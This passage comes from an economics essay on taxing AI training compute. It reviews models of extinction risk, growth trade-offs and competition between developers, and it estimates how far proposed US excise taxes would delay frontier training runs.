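With lives at $1 million each, the bill would fall back to $1 billion only if the run raised the chance of extinction by one in 8 million. Nobody can estimate the danger of a training run that precisely. Experts don't even agree on the total danger from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates that range from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). A tax proportional to these estimates would be over 9,000 times higher at the top than at the bottom, so whoever estimates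 the probability would largely set the tax.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Several economists have asked how much extinction risk society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. None of them computes a tax rate, but their answers suggest when the right rate would be high enough to stop development.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He chose the growth rate to be generous to AI, and calls his risk figures "completely made up". In his simplest model, society should keep using the AI as long as:

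annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption for the average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. At a 1 percent risk, using the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss equal to 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

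How soon that happens depends on how much people gain from extra consumption when they already have plenty. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With a coefficient of 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

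If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the cost of the first year rises to 12 percent of consumption. That exceeds the 10 percent gain, so society should stop development at once, even with log utility. A government that could not tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk would not know whether to allow decades of development or none. Jones's model also suggests that the right tax would rise over time, since the same risk does more harm, in money terms, to a richer population.

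Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In the first, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the second, AI takes over the main economic decisions and consumption grows by 30 percent a year, but everyone may die at the moment of takeover. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they find that society should choose the second future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. With log utility, the limit is about 45 percent.

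The 0.28 percent limit rests on an extreme value of life. The published results imply that a year of life in this version of the model is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's. With Jones's value, the same equations would give a limit of about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner say their framework can't be used to find the best rate of growth, so it can help decide whether to build such an AI at all, but not how much to slow down.

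### Harm and the cost of reducing it

Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). A Pigouvian tax on an industry that imposed this risk on every American would therefore exceed the country's annual output.

The right amount to spend is lower, because money removes only part of the risk. In his main case, Jones assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations in this case. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, he says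 the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, though he doubts that 4 percent was the ideal amount.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. A Pigouvian tax does not depend on how well safety spending works, so the right tax on a dangerous run is high even if nobody knows how to make the run safer.

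A compute tax could not pay for spending on this scale. For the United States, 8.1 percent of GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, or more than 45 times OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research, but does not answer.

### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while still learning about its dangers. In their model, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage grows along with the benefits.

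Waiting to adopt a technology can be better even when adopting it immediately would be worthwhile. In an invented example, a technology would earn $10 million a year for ten years, but there is a 10 percent chance that using it causes $500 million of permanent damage. A year of testing would show whether it is safe. Adopting it immediately is worth $50 million on average ($100 million of earnings minus $50 million of expected damage). Waiting a year is worth $81 million on average, because there is a 90 percent chance that the technology turns out to be safe and earns $90 million over the remaining nine years.

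A firm that doesn't pay for the damage would adopt the technology immediately. So would a firm that faced a fixed tax of $50 million, since waiting a year would lose it a year's earnings without lowering the tax. The firm would wait only if it expected the tax to change with the test results, to zero if the technology is safe and $500 million if it isn't. Similarly, the government would need to update the rate of an AI tax as evidence comes in.

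Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule treating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports their tentative conclusion that the best policy could be a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. However, their model is about using AI, and a tax on training cannot distinguish between sectors because a developer trains one general model that customers later use for everything from writing advertisements to running power stations.

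### The first developer to reach a new level

Dividing the harm of a run by the number of calculations in it makes sense only if every calculation is equally dangerous. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal thought the first run at a new level was more dangerous than later ones.

Suppose one developer trains a model that adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a second developer later trains a similar model that adds 0.001 percentage points. The expected harm is $1 billion from the first model and $100 million from the second. If both developers use the same amount of compute, a flat tax that collects the right total charges each of them $550 million. The first developer pays too little to discourage the more dangerous run, and the second pays more than five times the expected harm it causes.

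The commenter suggested a levy that depends on the state of the art. In an illustrative version, a new model would be taxed only on its parameters above a threshold of 30 percent of the leading model's count. If the leading model had 1 trillion parameters, the threshold would be 300 billion. A new model with 1.2 trillion parameters would then be taxed on 900 billion of them, a model with 400 billion would be taxed on 100 billion, and a model with 200 billion would not be taxed. The threshold would rise as the leading model grew.

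This answers much of the objection, but parameters are a poor measure of danger, because a developer could reach a new level of capability by giving a smaller model much more reinforcement learning. The government could instead charge a higher rate once a developer uses more compute on one model than anyone has before. It would also need to know about unreleased models, since a developer may be using the strongest model only internally.

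The size of the gap between leaders and followers is also uncertain. The commenter on Sammet and Wale called it an intuition and offered no data. Followers can add danger if they guard their models less carefully or let anyone download them. A lower rate for followers seems reasonable, but not a zero rate for a company just behind the leader.

### Benefits to other people

The economist Brian Albrecht argues that the right tax on compute could be negative, which would make it a subsidy. His first reason is learning by doing, in which chip makers get better as they produce more and later buyers gain from the lower prices. His second is that AI, like steam power or electricity, lets people in other industries invent things that its developers never planned and don't get paid for.

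If a run does $1 billion of expected harm and brings outsiders $1.5 billion of benefits, the government should subsidise it by $500 million. In the extinction example, the benefits to outsiders would have to exceed $800 billion to justify a subsidy. Albrecht qualifies his own argument by noting that Nvidia may keep most of the gains from learning to make better chips, in which case they are not external. He is also sceptical of externality arguments in general, because people can use them to claim either that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

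He also relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax the goods businesses use to make other goods. A tax on compute raises costs for everyone who uses AI, from drug companies to weather forecasters. That is a good reason not to tax compute for general revenue. The result doesn't rule out a corrective tax, because it assumes that using the good doesn't harm outsiders. Otherwise it would also rule out a pollution tax on the coal that power stations burn.

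Charging for uncertain harm can also deter useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. Liability resembles a Pigouvian tax because it makes companies pay for harm to others. The fall shows that such charges can strongly affect innovation, but it does not show whether the lost inventions were worth more than the harm avoided.

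Longer life may be the largest benefit of AI, because extra years of life keep their value as people get richer, while extra consumption is worth less and less. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) calculates that even with a risk aversion of 3, society should accept an extinction risk of up to about 25 percent if AI would halve death rates. Without the health benefits, the limit is 2 percent or less. He counts a death from cancer the same as a death caused by AI, so only the total risk of death matters. This treats extinction as a large number of individual deaths and gives no extra weight to the end of humanity.

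Growiec and Prettner reply that the danger from AI is probably far greater than any other extinction risk that AI could reduce. This doesn't fully answer Jones, whose result depends on ordinary deaths from disease. A better reply is that a tax would usually delay cures rather than prevent them. For a one-year delay, the government should weigh the lives that AI would have saved in that year against the danger that the delay removes.

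### Danger that builds up with time

A delay might also make a catastrophe more likely. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given strength in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are unknown. It depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

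Suppose developers need 20 months to reach some level of capability. The step hazard over the whole advance is 0.10, and the state hazard is 0.005 a month, or 0.10 in total. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 0.20 means an 18 percent chance. If a tax stretches the advance to 30 months, the total hazard rises to 0.25 and the chance to 22 percent. The slower path is safer only if the extra time lowers that total by more than a fifth.

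Whether that is achievable depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this. His main scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent over an 18-month advance at full speed. In this scenario, a developer that devoted all its compute to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. A ten-month delay would be well worth it, but only if developers used the time for safety research, which a plain compute tax does not encourage.

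The comparison also depends on how long risk is counted. After 20 months on the slower path, developers have covered only two-thirds of the distance, and the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 15 percent instead of 18 percent. Slowing down looks more dangerous only if risk is counted until developers reach the target, which makes sense if the world is safer once they get there. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to protect itself adequately. In that case, it may be best to grow faster to shorten the dangerous period. This argument fails if stronger models bring more danger and no better protection.

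Dangers unrelated to AI are a weak reason to hurry AI development. Growiec and Prettner suggest that natural risks alone would leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. Even an expected lifespan of 3,000 years would imply a risk of only about 0.03 percent a year, the same as three of the training runs in the first example.

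A tax on training can cover step hazard, because developers create it when they train a stronger model. State hazard would need a monthly charge on each model in use, at a higher rate for stronger models. If developers could get a refund of the tax on compute they use to serve customers, a compute tax would leave most of the state hazard untaxed.

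## How large a tax would have to be to change training plans

A developer could pay a $1 billion charge and still train the same model on the same schedule. The effect of a tax on training plans depends on how much less compute the developer buys when the price rises, and on how quickly growth in compute offsets that reduction.

### The delay from a constant tax

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, and the price elasticity is e. A tax at rate t multiplies the price of compute by 1 + t, so developers buy less by a factor of (1 + t)^e. They still reach any given size of run, but only after growth has made up for that factor. The delay in years is:

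delay = e × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. This is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. It holds if developers bear the whole tax and their compute keeps growing at the same rate.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the institute updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. With an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent tax halves the compute that developers buy, and they need about five months to make up a factor of two. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same tax delays them by only about a month and a half. The delays in months under several assumptions are:

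| Tax rate | e = 0.3, g = 5 | e = 1, g = 5 | e = 2, g = 5 | e = 1, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| 900% | 5.2 | 17.2 | 34.3 | 30.2 |

A developer with an elasticity of 1 has a fixed compute budget, so it buys half as much when the price doubles. A developer would choose a fixed budget if every doubling of compute added the same amount of revenue. If each doubling adds about $700 million, another 1 percent of compute adds about $10 million, regardless of the run's size. The developer keeps adding compute until 1 percent of it costs $10 million, so it spends $1 billion in total whatever the price of compute.

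The elasticity would be close to 0 for a developer that needs a certain amount of compute to keep up and can raise the extra money. It would be above 1 if the tax made investors lose confidence, because the developer would then face a higher price with a smaller budget.

The growth factor, g, is also uncertain, though less so than the elasticity. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6, which puts the delay from a 100 percent tax at between 4.6 and 6 months if the elasticity is 1. Growth may also slow without a tax. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose duration has increased about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If they don't make up for it with more chips, g would fall to about 3.6 and the delay would rise to 6.5 months.

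Chip production could also come to limit how fast developers' compute grows. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their share may be so large that their growth depends on total production. If g then fell to 2.5, a 100 percent tax would delay a run by about nine months, because the same tax causes a longer delay when compute is growing more slowly.

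### A single delay or slower growth

A constant tax shifts the path of compute only once. If it puts developers five months behind in the first year, they are still five months behind ten years later. To slow growth itself, the government has to keep raising the rate.

Suppose a government wants to cut the growth of training compute from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 1, the taxed price would have to double every year relative to the untaxed price, so the tax rate would be 100 percent after one year, 300 percent after two and 700 percent after three. With an elasticity of 0.3, the taxed price would have to rise tenfold each year on the same basis, so the rate would be about 900 percent after one year and 10,000 percent after two.

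The benefit also grows with time. A run 125 times as large as today's is three years away at the current pace, but would be five years and three months away if growth slowed to 2.5 times a year. But with an elasticity of 1, the tax rate needed to maintain that slower pace would by then have reached about 3,800 percent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) illustrates the difference between slowing AI progress and setting it back once. It measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon took twice as long to double, models that can do a month's work would arrive 4.8 years later. If every model's horizon were half as long but horizons kept doubling at the same rate, those models would arrive only 0.6 years later.

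Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this measure to compute. In their model, more training compute and better algorithms lengthen the horizon, and developers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments. Both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast (in logarithms), the horizon does too. Cutting compute growth from 5 times a year to 2.5 times reduces its logarithmic growth rate by 43 percent. The horizon doubled about every seven months in that period, and with the cut each doubling would have taken about a year.

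Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share training methods but differ in size. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and tests. They don't consider this result decisive, because there were only two families and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

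In OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model projects that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The slowdown in compute growth comes from OpenAI's budget, but a tax that kept rising could produce a similar one.

The result depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems could do much of the research without more experiments, a compute tax would slow progress less. The tax would still raise the cost of running those systems if it covered the company's internal inference.

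Lawmakers would find it hard to double the price of compute every year. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* proposes a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with model size, compute and data. Such a tax could slow growth without further legislation, because its average rate increases as runs get larger. For a developer with a growing budget and an elasticity of 1, cutting compute growth from 5 times a year to 2.5 times requires a tax that makes the total bill about 3.4 times as large each time compute doubles, compared with twice as large under an ordinary percentage tax.

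### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. The same amount of computing power therefore costs about a third less each year. A 49 percent tax would only return its price to the level of a year earlier.

Cheaper chips also shorten the seven-and-a-half-month delay in the earlier example of OpenAI's budget. With chips improving at the recent rate, a tripled budget buys about 4.5 times as much compute, so the delay from a tax that doubles the price falls to about five and a half months.

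A fixed charge per calculation grows relative to the untaxed price as chips get cheaper. If it starts at 100 percent of that price, it reaches 149 percent after one year, 222 percent after two and 331 percent after three. With an elasticity of 1, the charge would lower the growth of training compute from 5 times a year to about 4 times in the first year, and eventually to about 3.4 times. It would have some of the effect of a rising tax without a change in the rate, but much less than a doubling price would.

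Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Combined with a fivefold annual increase in training compute, this makes effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grow by a factor of about 17.5 a year. If a 100 percent tax halved training compute but algorithms kept improving as before, a given capability would arrive only about three months later.

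Algorithms might improve more slowly, because developers would also run fewer experiments. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this slowdown is temporary, and the delay gradually returns to about five months. A tax that applied only to final training runs would not cause this slowdown.

### No measured elasticity for frontier training

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of how much frontier developers cut back training when compute becomes more expensive, so the elasticities of 0.3, 1 and 2 in the table are illustrative.

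The closest evidence comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The paper compares the rental price of chips, relative to wages, with research compute per employee at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It uses 27 yearly observations of these companies between 2014 and 2024.

In the simpler version of their model, a 1 percent rise in the price of compute relative to wages reduces compute per employee by about 2.6 percent. In another version, which allows for experiments getting larger as the leading models do, the price has no measurable effect. If the relative price doubled, compute per employee would fall to about a sixth of its original level in the simpler version and stay the same in the other.

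Even a firm answer would not give the elasticity that matters for a tax, because a company could cut compute and staff by the same proportion. The data are also weak. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and notes that nobody yet has estimates of several developers' research spending over time. It suggests surveying research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. The survey could also cover what they would cut if compute cost twice as much.

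There is more evidence on how customers respond to the price of using finished models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic (an elasticity below 1). It also finds that hobbyists are very sensitive to price, while companies with critical tasks pay for the best models. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, based on other digital services.

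None of these figures applies directly to training, because a developer that pays more for compute is investing in a product it hasn't built yet, whereas a customer who pays more for a token gets the same answer as before.

Past price changes could in principle show how developers respond. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rental price of the H100 chip had risen by 40 percent by the spring of 2026, while developers were still looking for more chips. Their own demand helped to cause the increase. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, had nearly tripled in a single quarter, to more than $25 billion. The increase therefore doesn't show that developers ignore prices, because they might have rented even more chips at the old price.

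The same problem affects memory chips, whose price rose with the same surge in demand. To measure the elasticity, economists would need a price increase caused by a supply shock, such as a factory fire or an unexpected tariff. No one seems to have published a study of frontier training that uses one.

Research on electricity has mostly looked at how AI affects electricity prices, not how those prices affect AI. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) estimates that AI raised wholesale prices by more than 25 percent in the worst-affected zone of PJM, a power market that covers much of the eastern United States. Electricity was about 4 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so a 25 percent increase in electricity prices would have made that run about 1 percent more expensive. With an elasticity of 1, the delay would be about two days.

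Chip makers may also offset part of the tax by cutting their prices. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the cost of compute rises steeply at a global scale because the semiconductor industry cannot expand quickly. If a tax reduced demand everywhere, chip makers would rather sell for less than leave factories idle.

Suppose sellers supply 0.5 percent less when the price they receive falls by 1 percent, and developers buy 1 percent less when the price they pay rises by 1 percent. A 100 percent tax would raise the price to developers by only 26 percent, because sellers would cut their own prices by 37 percent. The delay would shrink from five months to less than two. If only one country imposed the tax, sellers would have less reason to cut prices, since they could sell to buyers elsewhere.

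Long contracts make developers slower to respond to a tax. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade. It must pay about 80 percent of this regardless, so a tax on calculations would only stop it from using the capacity for work worth less than the tax. A tax that discourages new data centres would take longer to have an effect, because the largest sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The elasticity is therefore probably lower in the first year or two than later.

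### A 10 percent excise and slower deductions

The taxes now being discussed in the US Congress would cause short delays under these assumptions. One of the highest proposed rates is Senator Gallego's 10 percent excise on data-centre revenue. An operator that wants to keep $90 after the tax has to charge $100, so the price of compute would rise by about 11 percent if operators passed on the full cost. With g at 5, this would delay a training run by 24 days if the elasticity is 1, or by a week if it is 0.3. Senator Wyden's excise, at a rate of 3 percent, would delay a run by about a week with an elasticity of 1, or about two days with an elasticity of 0.3.

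Economists use a formula called the user cost of capital to work out how slower tax deductions affect investment. Let u be the corporate tax rate and z the present value of the deductions for each dollar of equipment. The deductions save the company uz in tax, so a dollar of chips costs it 1 − uz. The company keeps only 1 − u of each dollar that the chips earn. To break even, a dollar of chips must therefore earn:

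(1 − uz) ÷ (1 − u)

When the company deducts the full price immediately, z is 1 and the chips only have to earn back their price. In the earlier example of losing bonus depreciation, with a 21 percent tax and an 8 percent discount rate, z falls to about 0.86 and the chips must earn 3.7 percent more. With an elasticity of 1, this would delay a training run by about eight days. At a discount rate of 15 percent, which would suit a riskier company, the chips must earn 6.1 percent more and the delay grows to 13 days.

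Both results are slightly too high, because compute also includes electricity and other running costs that companies can already deduct immediately. Even a developer without taxable profits would pay more to rent compute if its cloud provider lost the deduction and passed on the cost.

Gallego's proposal would also end bonus depreciation for data centres, according to Mayer Brown. At the 8 percent discount rate, the excise and the lost deduction together would raise the cost of compute by about 15 percent. The delay would be a little over a month with an elasticity of 1 and about ten days with an elasticity of 0.3.

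Revenue estimates also show that losing bonus depreciation mostly changes when companies pay tax. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that Senator Warner's bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but reduce revenue from 2034 onwards, because companies would by then be claiming the deductions they had to postpone. AI companies and their suppliers could absorb such a charge, since $6.9 billion is less than 1 percent of the world's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

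### What developers can afford

OpenAI plans to buy about $50 billion of compute in 2026, before tax. If it bought all of it, Gallego's excise would cost it about $5.6 billion a year, while a 20 percent tax would cost $10 billion, a 100 percent tax $50 billion and a 900 percent tax $450 billion.

OpenAI could pay the smaller sums by raising more money. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion of funding commitments at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Peterson. Its revenue was then about $2 billion a month. By the autumn, it was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to news reports. At that valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of a 20 percent tax by selling less than 1 percent of the company. A 100 percent tax would require selling about 3.6 percent, and a 900 percent tax about a third. Even the largest technology investors would hesitate to put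 up $450 billion for one year's tax, so OpenAI would have to cut its training long before the rate reached 900 percent.

OpenAI already depends on investors. According to a Financial Times report cited by Peterson, it projected in a private presentation that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it takes in. Even if its compute spending stayed at $50 billion a year, a 20 percent tax would add $50 billion to that deficit over those five years. Compute spending will probably grow, and the tax would grow with it.

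Anthropic has more revenue relative to its compute costs. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion. A 20 percent tax on its compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have cost it about $1.8 billion. A flat charge of $1 billion on a training run, as in the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, would be about 2 percent of its annualized revenue in May. It would be about half a percent of the $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue that Anthropic forecasts for 2028, according to Reuters.

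Anthropic is also at financial risk if its revenue grows more slowly than expected. Many of its large customers reportedly lack long-term contracts, while most of its own infrastructure payments are fixed. A tax on top of those payments could force it to cut other spending, perhaps including safety research, before it gave up any compute.

A permanent tax could affect training more than its yearly cost suggests, because investors would expect it to continue for as long as they own the company. Peterson calculates that OpenAI would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue in the tenth year to justify its March valuation, if investors want a 15 percent annual return and the company eventually keeps 25 percent of its revenue as cash.

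Suppose compute costs are half of revenue by then, and OpenAI can neither avoid a 20 percent compute tax nor pass it on. Its cash margin would fall from 25 to 15 percent, and by Peterson's equation, it would need about $2.3 trillion of revenue. If investors instead accept a 10 percent return and expect a 40 percent margin, the same tax would raise the required revenue only from $347 billion to about $470 billion. Investors who don't believe that OpenAI can earn the extra revenue would pay less for its shares, leaving it with less money for training. Developers that rely on outside money could therefore cut back more than you would expect from their current bank balances.

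### Thin margins and large prizes

Some opponents of data-centre taxes expect much larger effects. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute adds a 3 percent revenue tax to a Tax Foundation model of a stand-alone $1 billion data centre. The data centre takes in $220 million a year and makes a 15 percent profit before tax, or $33 million. Existing taxes take 24 percent of this profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California, mostly through taxes on property and electricity. The new tax would cost $6.6 million, another 20 percent of the profit, and would leave the operator in Santa Clara County with no profit.

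Michel's arithmetic is correct for an operator that can neither raise its prices nor deduct the new tax from its taxable profit. If the operator could deduct it at the federal rate of 21 percent, the total in Santa Clara County would be about 96 percent. If it could also charge customers 3.1 percent more, its profit would return to the old level. Its American competitors would face the same tax, so many customers would have to accept the higher price. In Charlotte, the total would be 44 percent even without the deduction or the price increase. The tax would mainly threaten operators in expensive places and those with fixed-price contracts.

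A 3 percent tax could put some operators out of business and still delay frontier training by only about a week. If the weakest operators stopped building data centres, rents would rise until the others could earn a normal profit again. That rise would be small, and a developer that rents most of its compute would hardly notice it.

Developers accept losses that a data-centre operator could not, because they expect much larger profits later. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Peterson, and kept expanding. A tax that takes all of this year's profit has little effect on a company that has none, unless the tax makes the next model cost more than the company expects to earn from it.

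For some projects, the response would be all or nothing. Suppose a developer needs $2 billion of compute to train a model that can replace an entire profession, and expects to earn $10 billion from it. A smaller model would earn nothing. The developer would buy all the compute at any tax below 400 percent and none at a higher rate, so no single elasticity describes its behaviour.

At a tax of 900 percent, the compute would cost $20 billion and the developer would wait. If chips and algorithms keep improving at the rates above, the same model would cost about a fifth as much to train after a year. The taxed cost would fall to $10 billion in about five months, and the developer could then go ahead.

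## How competition between developers changes a tax's effect

A developer with no rivals could wait five months for cheaper chips and lose little. A developer with a close rival may lose customers while it waits, so its response to a tax depends on what it expects the rival to do.

A tax that slows every developer need not put any of them at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good developers compete for one market. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and performance grows with the square root of compute. If one developer halves its compute alone, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 41 percent. If a tax leads both to halve their compute, each keeps its 50 percent chance. Each developer therefore loses less from a shared cut than from the same cut made alone. Whether the slower race is safer depends on how much the developers cut capability research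 and how much they cut safety research.

### Performance and safety from the same compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of compute affects this choice. Each developer buys compute and divides it into an amount X_p for performance and an amount X_s for safety:

performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. A and B are productivity factors. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. If β is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles performance.

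The exponent θ measures how much an increase in performance reduces safety. With θ at 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. θ could be zero or negative for products that sell only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars.

The better performer is likelier to win, and the winner collects a fixed prize if no disaster happens. A disaster cancels the prize and costs every developer something. A developer's expected payoff is:

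(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × its cost) − compute bill

In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently of the others, while in another version only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to search for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own.

### When expensive compute makes the race safer

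With identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if:

θ > α ÷ β

Less compute weakens safety research, but it also produces less powerful models, which are easier to keep safe. If a developer multiplies its compute for safety research and its compute for building models by the same factor c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

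Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a tax leads developers to halve both amounts. Each developer's odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19 percent if θ is 1.5 and fall by about 16 percent if θ is 0.5. If two developers each start with odds of 9 to 1, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 81 percent before the tax. The tax raises that chance to about 84 percent if θ is 1.5 and lowers it to about 78 percent if θ is 0.5.

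In this model, a tax of roughly 100 percent halves compute, because the fixed prize gives developers a roughly fixed budget for compute and so an elasticity of about 1. When safety improves, further safety work is worth less to developers, so they move some compute back to performance. This shrinks the safety improvement but does not reverse it.

If safety research benefits less from compute than capability research does, the condition is easier to meet. With α at 0.25 and β at 0.5, θ only has to exceed 0.5.

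Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew, which suggests that cheaper compute could improve safety in some cases. But teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may be much easier than keeping control of a system that outperforms its developers. Without better evidence, a government can't be confident that a plain compute tax would make the race safer.

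Exempting safety research would make the tax more dependable. If developers halved their performance compute but not their safety compute, the odds of avoiding disaster would rise by 68 percent with θ at 1.5 and by 19 percent with θ at 0.5. The tax would then improve safety whenever θ is above zero, as long as developers did not relabel capability research as safety research.

A close race would make relabelling more tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety work as taking time and computation that slow a developer down, and argues that developers in the race between the United States and China are choosing to minimise it. It cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence. The closures are suggestive, but they do not show how much compute safety research gained or lost.

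### A lower price for one developer

Governments could also tax developers unequally, for example by exempting one. Jensen and colleagues study subsidies, which create a similar difference in the price of compute. They find that a large enough subsidy for a single developer brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100 percent. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend the subsidized compute on safety instead of performance.

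A small subsidy can have the opposite effect. Unless θ is low, the favoured developer uses some of the extra compute to build a stronger model, which is harder to keep safe, while its rivals are still close enough to threaten it. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that earns more from a stronger model, or wants to build it sooner for its own sake, would keep improving performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

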